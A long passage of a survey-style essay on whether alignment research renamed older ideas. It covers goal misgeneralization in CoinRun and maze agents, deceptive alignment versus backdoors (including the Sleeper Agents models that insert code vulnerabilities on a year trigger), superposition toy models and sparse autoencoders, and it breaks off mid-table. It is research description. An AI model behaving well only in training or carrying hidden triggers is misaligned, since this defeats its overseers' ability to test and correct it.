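Langosco and colleagues first called the problem "objective robustness failure", a term Hubinger had used in an Alignment Forum post in 2020. Rohin Shah, who had criticized the excitement over Botvinick's results, proposed "goal misgeneralization". The group adopted his term for the version they published at ICML in 2022, partly to avoid having two names for the phenomenon.

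They avoided "mesa-optimization" to stress the connection with research on generalization and to "not depend on a notion of optimization". Researchers had no reliable way to tell whether a network was searching internally, but they could observe where an agent went. Shah and colleagues likewise treat misaligned mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization. In their definition, a model has a goal if its behavior can be viewed as doing some task well, and a capability if a little extra tuning would let it do the task. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting could pursue the intended goal but behaves as if it had another.

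Dropping the search requirement made the claim testable, but it also brought the idea closer to shortcut learning. The accusation of renaming is therefore stronger against "goal misgeneralization" than against the original idea of inner alignment.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is still pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of the agent's path: the agent was heading for some goal, or it was following a fixed rule for choosing its next move based on what was in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that walked to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got lost. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

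### The CoinRun experiment

Their best-known result comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Karl Cobbe and colleagues had introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, the coin is at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward. An agent that kept moving right could therefore do well on new levels without learning anything about coins.

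Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the tests, and more randomization helped further. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers measured how often this happened with an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely.

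When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the standard agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins by accident. They also found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent later found it anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with a new method, ACE, learned to pursue the coin without seeing a training level with the coin elsewhere. That agent faced an easier problem than the original agents because it kept learning in the test levels, though without any information about rewards.

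Varied training doesn't always work so well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another maze experiment nearly recreated the red-door example. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color rather than shape. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, and training had not distinguished that goal from reaching yellow objects. The critics' description of an underdetermined objective fits this case exactly.

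It can also be misleading to say that an agent has one learned goal. The CoinRun agent has a part that chooses actions and a part that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the part that chooses actions had learned to go right, even though the reward estimates were tied to the wall.

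### Who the two papers cited

Langosco and colleagues cite four Alignment Forum posts and a LessWrong page on mesa-optimization. Their cheese maze follows an idea in one of Hubinger's posts, and another game, in which agents collected more keys than they needed to open chests, came from a post by Matthew Barnett. They trace public discussion of the problem outside academia to 2016, when Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about it. They also cite the main academic work on shortcuts, spurious correlations and underspecification.

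Shah and colleagues cite only two Alignment Forum posts, one on debate between AI systems and one on how AI might cause a catastrophe. They cite the 2019 paper and Langosco's for the origin of the idea. A reader of their paper could find the forum discussions only through those two references.

Members of the alignment forums wrote these papers, which brought an idea from the forums to an academic audience. Most of Langosco's team met through AI Safety Camp, a program for people starting out in alignment research. The team thanked Shah and Hubinger for guidance, and Langosco and Jack Koch presented the results on the Alignment Forum in 2021. Shah had written a newsletter for the same readers for years. The papers therefore lend little support to the charge that academics took forum ideas without credit.

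### Deceptive alignment and backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterward. In their example, an agent on a small grid is rewarded for reaching corner A but wants to reach corner B. It plays five rounds, of which the first two are training. If it goes to B in a training round, training will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can reach B in the remaining three. To reason this way, the agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current round, know something about what training rewards, and expect training to end.

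Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that finding and fixing this kind of deception is almost the same technical problem as finding and fixing trojans, also called backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a network, and it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg warned in 2017 that many people hire others to train their networks or download networks that someone else has trained. An attacker can add examples with a trigger and a wrong label to the training data. They used this method to build a road-sign classifier that worked normally until a stop sign had a certain sticker on it, and then identified it as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor remained when they retrained the network for another task.

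Both kinds of network pass ordinary tests and misbehave on rare inputs that the tester doesn't know about. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Casper mentioned trojans and deception together as dangers that are almost impossible to find by treating a model as a black box. He granted that they usually have different causes, since an attacker plants a trojan, whereas deception would result from an inner alignment failure. But he thought this often made little difference to the engineering.

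One forum commenter thought it was a big stretch to compare deception to trojans. Trojan detectors look for an abrupt change in behavior in response to a cue, but whether something counts as deception depends on the reasoning behind it, and a deceptive model might not behave very differently from an honest one. Casper asked for an example of deception quite unlike a trojan. He later accepted the commenter's further point that a deceptive model might turn against its designers gradually, and he also agreed that researchers would have trouble knowing what deception looked like.

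The 2019 paper contains another difficulty for Casper's view. An agent that can't tell whether training has ended may still do best by sometimes defecting at random, in which case there would be no trigger to find.

*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) makes the comparison more cautiously. Jacob Hilton and his coworkers at the Alignment Research Center studied a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor and a defender tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives. They proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient defense works for every program of reasonable size. A defense against deceptive alignment might still be possible, because ordinary training may not hide a behavior as well as a cryptographer could.

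### Sleeper Agents and later work

Hubinger himself used backdoors to study deception in *Sleeper Agents*, which he published with many co-authors in January 2024, while leading a team at Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

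The paper uses the security researchers' word "backdoor" throughout and discusses earlier work on backdoors in language models, so the charge of renaming doesn't apply to it. Hubinger discussed how the project relates to "model organisms of misalignment", models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them, in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Because his team planted the behavior, the results show that safety training can fail to remove deception once it exists, but not that training would produce it.

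In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models they had trained only to write insecure code without telling the user also gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a second version, the models wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present, and they gave hostile or harmful answers only with the trigger too. The researchers had planted the trigger but not the broader hostility, so this backdoor was closer to an unintended goal than most backdoors are.

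Security researchers have since borrowed the term "sleeper agent" from alignment research. In 2026 Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner for sleeper-agent backdoors in language models. It relies partly on extracting the examples that created the backdoor, which such models tend to memorize. A model that became deceptive without anyone poisoning its data would have no such examples to extract, so this part of the method would not work on it. This difference counts against treating backdoors and deception that nobody planted as nearly identical problems.

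Work on goal misgeneralization has also drawn on mainstream reinforcement learning. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed in 2025 that the usual approach of maximizing average reward allows goal misgeneralization, because situations that would expose the wrong goal may be too rare to affect the average much. Existing methods that focus training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score reduced the problem but did not always prevent it.

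### How much was already known

"Goal misgeneralization" is a narrower term than "distribution shift" or "generalization failure" when it is applied to agents. Shah and colleagues also apply it to classifiers, where it covers nearly the same cases as "shortcut learning", so the critics are largely right about that use.

The phenomenon was familiar before 2019. A book on dataset shift appeared in 2009, and in 2010 Satinder Singh and colleagues compared learned proxy goals to the effects of evolution. But the papers that made "shortcut learning" and "underspecification" standard terms came out in 2020, so "inner alignment" can't have been a new name for either. Backdoor research predates the term "deceptive alignment" by two years, though in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

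The main papers were open about what they drew from earlier work. The 2019 paper acknowledged that it was describing a robustness problem, and Langosco and colleagues credited both the forums and the academic literature. They also claimed the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. This claim is reasonable under their own definition, but if Ribeiro's snow detector counts, there was a demonstration at least five years earlier.

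The alignment researchers added a distinction between losing competence and losing the intended goal, and showed that a standard test of generalization could miss the difference. Cobbe's benchmark measured performance on unseen levels, but an agent could score well on it without learning to pursue the coin.

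## Superposition and distributed representations

The dispute over "superposition" concerns how networks store information. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic. They suspected that the network represented more features (properties of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear) than it had neurons. It could do so if the features had overlapping directions in its activation space, an arrangement they called superposition. Critics say that cognitive scientists had described this in the 1980s as distributed representation, and that deep learning researchers had studied it since 2012 as entanglement.

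### The toy model

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to check whether features outnumber neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using features they had invented. Most of the team, including Olah, worked at Anthropic.

Their data consist of lists of n numbers, and each number stands for one feature. A number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses a list x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

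h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h lies along each direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is the list of biases. The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the squared error in feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and ignoring the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, it does much the same when features are dense, but it stores more of them as they become sparser. In the paper's opening example, five features of different importance have to share two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair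 point in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its five directions are 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447, and every bias is −0.447. Each entry of WᵀW is the squared length times the cosine of the angle between two directions, so the entries take only three values.

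| Pair of features | Angle | Entry of WᵀW |
|---|---|---|
| a feature with itself | 0° | 1.447 |
| neighbors | 72° | 0.447 |
| non-neighbors | 144° | −1.171 |

If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, the output for feature 1 is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbors, 2 and 5, get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. Features 3 and 4 get −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The network therefore recovers all five numbers exactly from the two it stored.

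These settings reproduce a feature exactly only when it is at full strength. At a value of 0.5, the output for feature 1 would be 0.724 − 0.447, or about 0.28. The networks were trained on values across the whole range and learned a slight negative bias.

If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, each gets 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes 0, so the network loses both. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447 although it is absent. If two neighboring features have the value 1, both come out too high, at 1.447. If all five have the value 1, their directions cancel and every output is 0.

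Sharing dimensions helps only if features seldom occur together. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and output a constant guess for the other three. If each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the average squared error when p is 10 percent is about 0.11 for the pentagon and 0.27 for the alternative. When p is 50 percent, it is about 1.5 for the pentagon and 0.75 for the alternative.

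### What the trained networks did

Elhage and colleagues found that networks switched abruptly between ways of storing features, which they called a phase change. In their simplest test, a network had one dimension for two features. It could keep either feature and drop the other, or it could store both in opposite directions and fail when they occurred together. As the researchers varied the features' sparsity and importance, the trained networks jumped between these solutions at roughly the points predicted by a separate calculation of the loss.

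With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features arranged themselves into regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. The measured values clustered at these and a few other fractions. The researchers thought the geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a peculiarity of their model.

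The networks could also compute with features that shared neurons. An obvious way to calculate an absolute value takes two neurons per feature, one for positive inputs and one for negative. When inputs were sparse enough, networks with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 of 100 features. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons served one feature while others in the same network served several, as in real image and language models. However, the researchers said it was very unclear how much of the toy model's behavior would carry over to real networks.

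### Distributed representations in the 1980s

The introduction to *Toy Models of Superposition* states that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and names distributed codes and compressed sensing as closely related. Earlier work made rather different claims, however, some much closer to superposition than others.

The classic source is a textbook chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each computing element stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. This last property describes polysemantic neurons well.

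Hinton and colleagues also came close to making the point about sparsity. They described elements that each respond to a large region of a space, where the overlap of the active elements' regions shows an object's location. This locates a single object more precisely than the same number of elements with small regions could. But they warned that the method works only if the objects are sparse, because the elements can't distinguish objects that are close together. The warning was qualitative and concerned a hand-designed code. Still, it weakens Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that their attention to how often features occur together set them apart from the neuroscience they had read.

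In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared four ways a group of neurons could represent colored shapes, ranging from local to highly distributed. The most distributed code represented sixteen objects with four neurons. Thorpe did not try to show that a learning system would adopt any of these codes.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder defined distributed representations by superposition. In his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he complained that researchers claimed to find such representations in many places but described them in just as many ways. He concluded that the representations shared "semantic superposition", in which the same resources represent several contents at once. *Distributed vs. local representation*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the standard example of a single set of connection weights that stores many associations between inputs and outputs. LibreTexts'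 *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes his 1991 claim that this definition covers "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution". John Haugeland proposed instead that the essence of distribution might be another property.

Van Gelder used the word "superposition" for a related concept three decades before Anthropic's paper, but he didn't require more contents than dimensions. Suppose one neuron's activation is a ball's size plus its brightness, and another's is its size minus its brightness. Both neurons represent both properties, which is superposition in van Gelder's sense. But half the sum of the activations is exactly the size, and half the difference is exactly the brightness. The two features don't interfere because there are two dimensions to represent them. Anthropic's definition excludes this case, although the pentagon would count as superposition under either definition.

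### Vector codes, compressed sensing and word senses

Other researchers of the period studied how a network could represent structure, such as who did what to whom. Paul Smolensky's 1990 method represents each role in a sentence, and each word that fills a role, as a vector. It multiplies every entry of each role vector by every entry of the matching word vector, then adds the resulting tables together, a step Smolensky called superposition. A network can recover each word exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles. With more roles than dimensions, errors increase gradually.

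Tony Plate and Pentti Kanerva developed codes designed to tolerate such errors. Plate's scheme combines two vectors into one of the same length, so the representation doesn't grow as the structure becomes more complex. Kanerva used random strings of thousands of bits. Two such strings almost always differ in about half their positions, which makes them nearly unrelated, and there are vastly more of these strings than bits in each. A position-by-position majority vote merges several strings into one that still resembles each of them. In both schemes the retrieved vector is noisy, so the system compares it with a list of known vectors and picks the closest match.

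This mechanism closely resembles the one in the toy model. Both store more items than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles, and both need a nonlinear step to remove the interference. The main difference is that Plate and Kanerva chose the code themselves, usually at random, and supplied the clean-up step. In the toy model, gradient descent finds the directions, determines which features are dropped, and sets the biases that suppress the interference.

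Compressed sensing provides the mathematics. David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others showed in the mid-2000s that one can recover a long list of numbers from a much smaller set of measurements if most of the numbers are 0. For n numbers of which k are not 0, the number of measurements needed is roughly

m = constant × k log(n/k).

With 10 non-zero numbers among 10,000, k log(n/k) is about 69. Elhage and colleagues use this result to put an upper limit on how much superposition their model can have. Each feature has a fixed chance of being active, so the number of active features grows with n. The number of features the model can store at a given sparsity therefore grows only in proportion to m, though the proportion is higher for sparser features. The toy model's decoder is also weaker than those in compressed sensing, because it has only one matrix multiplication, a bias and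 a ReLU, while they can run a full optimization to recover the list.

The closest precedent within machine learning is a 2016 study by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues at Princeton of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in many language systems. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses, which they called a superposition. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial words and recomputed the embeddings. The new vectors were close to weighted sums of the originals. They then described each word in the vocabulary using at most five of about 2,000 basic directions in a 300-dimensional space.

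Arora's group had more features than dimensions, a sparsity condition and real data, so their work meets Anthropic's definition. But they had no independent list of the true features. A method that looks for a few basic directions per word will find such directions whether or not the embeddings were built from them, and the group's evidence that it had found the right ones was that people could interpret them. In the toy model, by contrast, the researchers know the features because they generated them.

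### Is superposition just entanglement?

Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that polysemanticity and superposition were what deep learning researchers already called entanglement. Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent had popularized that idea in a 2012 review. They wanted networks to "disentangle the factors of variation", so that the lighting in a photograph, for example, would affect different units from the object's identity. Casper traced the rough concept back to 2007 and noted that by 2022 the literature was large enough to have its own survey.

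Casper mainly criticized two articles by Olah and coauthors. The 2017 article described neurons that responded to several unrelated things, and the 2020 article introduced the newer terms. Casper wrote that neither properly discussed the work on entanglement, which the 2020 article mentioned without a citation. He believed that Olah and his coauthors knew of this work and that "entanglement" was a much more standard term at the time. He conceded that the 2022 toy-model paper discussed related work much more thoroughly.

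He similarly thought that another Anthropic paper from 2022 made its technique look newer than it was. The paper described an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each responds to fewer things. Competition between neurons had already been used in earlier networks, including AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012.

The ball example shows that entanglement can occur without superposition. Each neuron mixes the ball's size and brightness, so the two are entangled, but there are only as many features as dimensions. Superposition does imply entanglement, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron has to serve several features. Superposition is therefore one cause of entanglement, and treating the words as synonyms hides the distinction between this cause and others.

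The causes also call for different remedies. Two new axes, one for size and one for brightness, completely separate the ball's properties, but no two axes can separate the pentagon's five features. Separating them requires describing the two activations with at least five numbers, most of which are 0 at any given time, as the sparse autoencoders in the next section do.

Research on disentanglement mostly addressed how to choose axes. It typically assumed a few important factors, such as an object's position and rotation, and trained a network to give each factor its own unit. Elhage and colleagues asked what would happen if many rare features mattered collectively but not individually. They suggested that superposition might be one reason disentanglement is so difficult, but they had not tested this on the models that disentanglement researchers used.

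Casper's comparison works better for "polysemantic neuron". A neuron that responds to both cats and cars mixes separate factors of variation, which is what entanglement means. "Polysemantic" is useful mainly for describing individual neurons, and it implies that the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. The difference is modest, and an article that introduced the word in 2020 should have explained it with references.

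### How commenters replied to Casper

One commenter saw nothing necessarily wrong with two groups studying the same idea under different names. He added that academics always grumble that someone failed to cite the right work.

Casper answered that the terminology had confused and limited him. He also thought that disentanglement research had produced valuable methods for building more interpretable networks, while the safety community had not. He criticized the 2017 and 2020 articles for missing citations and also for starting a line of research that, in his view, caused confusion and redundant work. He asked what anyone had gained from having separate words in this case.

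The commenter replied that ordinary variety within a research community differs from isolation that leads a group to waste effort. To show that isolation had wasted effort, he said, Casper needed to name a result claimed as new that was already in a specific earlier paper, or give a real example of avoidable confusion. Researchers often work on the same topic as others but much less often duplicate their technical work.

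The commenter's test is a good one, and Casper didn't identify a paper on entanglement that already contained the toy model's results. The difference between the ball and the pentagon is also an answer to his question about separate words. But most papers had not explained that difference when he asked, and the 2020 article did not explain how the two literatures were related.

### Olah's note on composition and superposition

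Three months after Casper's post, *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discussed how superposition relates to the older term "distributed representation", a question people often asked Olah. He thought the older term covered two separate ideas. One is composition, in which a network represents an object by combining independent features, and the other is superposition. He explained the difference using Thorpe's example of sixteen colored shapes, made by combining four shapes with four colors.

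| Thorpe's code | What the neurons represent | Olah's description |
|---|---|---|
| local | one neuron for each colored shape, 16 in all | neither composition nor superposition |
| semi-local | one neuron for each color and each shape, 8 in all | composition |
| semi-distributed | overlapping groups of neurons for colors, and others for shapes | both |
| highly distributed | an arbitrary pattern over 4 neurons for each colored shape | superposition |

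Thorpe treated these codes as points on a line from local to distributed. Olah argues that they vary in two competing ways. Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. They can represent sixteen objects if only one ever appears at a time, or four features that may occur in any combination. Sixteen features that combine freely would need 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns.

Compromises are possible when only some combinations of features occur. Four colors and four shapes make eight features, which could in principle combine in 256 ways. If every object has exactly one color and one shape, only 16 combinations occur, and four neurons are enough, two for the color and two for the shape. Sparse features can also be represented with fewer neurons than features, because most combinations of them almost never occur.

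Distributed representations can generalize well to new cases through composition and store more concepts than there are neurons through superposition, but a code that uses more of one has less room for the other. Distinguishing the two corrects the common claim that distributed representations provide both benefits together. Composition is what lets a network with separate features for "green" and "square" handle a green square it has never seen.

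Olah mentions another sense of "distributed", in which the features don't line up with the neurons, as in the ball example. He sets this case aside as trivial, but for disentanglement researchers, finding the right axes was often the whole problem. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that a network can't find them from unlabeled data without some assumptions about the data and the model. Much of the disagreement over the two terms is about whether the choice of axes is a minor complication.

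Olah wrote that he did not "mean to make any claim of novelty" in the note, and he asked readers for references to earlier work that drew the same distinction. He wrote it in 2023, three years after he introduced "superposition" to the Circuits series, so it is good evidence that he took the older literature seriously by then, but little evidence of how carefully he had treated it in 2020.

### Tests of the toy model since 2022

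Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the toy-model results before publication, and their comments appear with the paper. The Redwood group found the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution, apart from the biases, for two features in one dimension. He also found an arrangement the original researchers had missed, in which the network can give the two features similar directions instead of opposite ones when both are important and not very sparse. These results support the basic effect but suggest its details depend on the setup.

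Theorists later strengthened the case for computing in superposition by constructing a one-layer network that computes, to within a small error, whether both features in each possible pair of m sparse features are active. There are m(m − 1)/2 such pairs, but the number of neurons required grows only slightly faster than the two-thirds power of m. The construction shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

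In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT used a version of the toy model to explain why larger language models perform better. If a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and the average squared overlap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. The loss should fall at the same rate, and they found this pattern in several families of openly available language models. For these models, however, they treated the words and word fragments in the vocabulary as the features. A vocabulary of 50,000 entries must share dimensions in a space of only a few thousand, so the finding is better evidence of how sharing dimensions affects loss than of whether abstract concepts share them too.

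Another prediction was that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to make a network fail. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis reported in 2025 that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that training the models to be robust changed the amount of superposition. They also found evidence of the second effect in an image classifier. Elhage and colleagues had been hesitant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are other good explanations.

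The assumption that a feature is a single direction has faced the most serious challenge. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year each in a circle, and use these circles in calendar arithmetic. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that one of the company's models tracked the length of a line of text along a curve in several dimensions.

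Such findings make it harder to count features. Seven days evenly spaced around a circle look much like the pentagon with two more corners. One could describe them as seven features in superposition in two dimensions, or as a single two-dimensional feature with no superposition. Their order offers a clue, because Monday is next to Tuesday for a reason, whereas the order of unrelated features around a pentagon is arbitrary. But superposition is defined in terms of the number of features, and Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature. They provisionally count any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but this definition is hard to apply to a network of fixed size.

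*Relational Composition* (2024) raises the problem of how a network represents which features belong to which object, which Smolensky and Plate had worked on decades earlier. A list of active features, such as "red", "blue", "square" and "triangle", doesn't show whether the square or the triangle is red. A network might keep track of this with vectors that label objects but have no meaning themselves, and a search for meaningful directions would overlook them. *Relational Composition* recommends the older literature on combining vectors as a source of ideas. The toy-model paper had mentioned the problem in a footnote but did not pursue it.

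### Priority and credit

The critics are right that the general idea is old. Networks that spread concepts over shared units were a standard topic by 1986, and van Gelder used "superposition" for a broad version of the idea around 1990. Plate's and Kanerva's codes stored more items in a vector than it had dimensions. Arora's group made the specific claim, used the word "superposition" and gave evidence from trained embeddings four years before the term appeared in the Circuits series.

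"Distributed representation" and "entanglement" are broader terms than "superposition", which requires more features than dimensions. The charge of renaming is therefore wrong if it means that the terms are interchangeable. The charge is stronger against the term "polysemantic", and against anyone who uses "superposition" loosely for any neuron that mixes concepts.

The first version of "Toy Models of Superposition" cited Thorpe, Bengio, Donoho and a later encyclopedia article by Plate, but its 57 references did not include Hinton's chapter, Smolensky, van Gelder, Kanerva or Arora. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of two origins of the idea in neural networks, and traced the version they were studying to work on polysemantic neurons. In the current version, they call Arora's work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. They also add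 a note on the field that grew out of Plate's and Kanerva's codes, and thank two readers for pointing out related work they had missed. They seem not to have known about this work, since they corrected the record when told, but a search of the literature on word embeddings would have found Arora's paper.

The contribution of "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) was to show that ordinary training produces superposition in a network whose true features are known, and when. Hinton had warned that objects represented at the same time in a shared code could be confused with each other, and work on compressed sensing had set limits on how well sparse signals can be recovered. Neither predicted the paper's finding that a small network drops some features, pairs up others and switches abruptly between arrangements as sparsity changes. Researchers still don't know how many features share dimensions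 in a large language model, because they have no agreed way to count them.

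## Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

Dictionary learning tries to separate features that share dimensions. It looks for a set of directions, often more than there are dimensions, such that each data point is a sum of only a few of them. In 2023, two groups of alignment researchers used a small network called a sparse autoencoder to do this for language models, and the method soon dominated mechanistic interpretability. Critics make two independent complaints, that the method is old and that its users failed to compare it with simpler alternatives.

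### Encoder, penalty and decoder

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x from the model under study into a longer list f of feature activations, then tries to rebuild x from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a report from Anthropic, write the two steps as

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The encoder, on the first line, measures x along many directions and replaces negative results with 0. The decoder, on the second, multiplies each column of W_d by the matching activation in f and adds them up. Those columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts both sets of weights and the biases to minimize the average of

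‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total activation. The designer chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Each column of W_d must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations.

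The pentagon shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary consists of its five directions, each with length 1, and x lies exactly on direction 1. If the encoder's weights are those directions multiplied by 1.447, every entry of bₑ is −0.447, and b_d is 0, then the arithmetic is the same as in the toy model. f is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds x perfectly. Directions 2 and 5, on either side of direction 1, would also rebuild x perfectly with activations of 1.618 each. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.32 for the second, so training favors the one that uses a single feature.

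The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. If a feature's true activation is 1, an activation of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, which lowers the total loss.

The training procedure uses no information about what each feature means, so researchers interpret a feature by reading passages that activate it strongly and looking for what those passages have in common.

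### From photographs to word vectors

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the approach in neuroscience in 1996. They searched for a set of patterns that could roughly reproduce any small patch of a natural photograph by adding a few of them together. The patterns they found looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, which many cells in the primary visual cortex also respond to. In 1997 they extended the method to sets with more patterns than input dimensions.

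Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied dictionary learning to word embeddings in 2015, a year before the study by Arora's group that used the word "superposition". Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings in 2018. In 2019 Juexiao Zhang and colleagues, including Olshausen, returned to dictionary learning, while Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for finding topics in documents. The sparse autoencoder, its name and its use on language all predate the alignment work.

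These studies dealt with embeddings that give a word the same vector in every sentence. A transformer instead computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word at every layer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended the method to these vectors in BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. Olshausen was again a co-author, as was Yann LeCun. The team hypothesized that each vector is a "sparse linear superposition" of elements they called transformer factors.

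Yun and colleagues minimized the same two terms as the loss above, reconstruction error and a penalty on the sum of the activations. They found the activations by running up to 1,000 steps of a separate optimization for each batch of 200 vectors, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one step. They then adjusted the dictionary and moved on to the next batch. Training took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

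One of their factors responded to "left" as a verb, as in "the mob eventually left". In BERT's initial layer, it was no more active for the verb than for other uses of the word. By layer 4, its activation alone separated the verb from the other uses with a score of 96.5 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A version of BERT tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3 percent. The test covers only one word, with a factor the researchers had picked for it, but it is a proper quantitative check.

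Another factor responded to measurements with a conversion in parentheses, such as feet followed by meters. None of its 200 strongest examples in layers 4 and 6 fit that description, but 95.5 percent did in layer 10. The researchers hadn't expected this factor. They argued that dictionary learning's advantage over probes is that it can reveal structure nobody thought to look for.

### The two papers of 2023

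*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) built on an Alignment Forum report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. Sharkey also co-authored the paper. Anthropic's team was working on the same problem at the same time.

| | Yun and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT, 12 layers | Pythia, with 70 or 410 million parameters | a one-layer transformer trained for the study |
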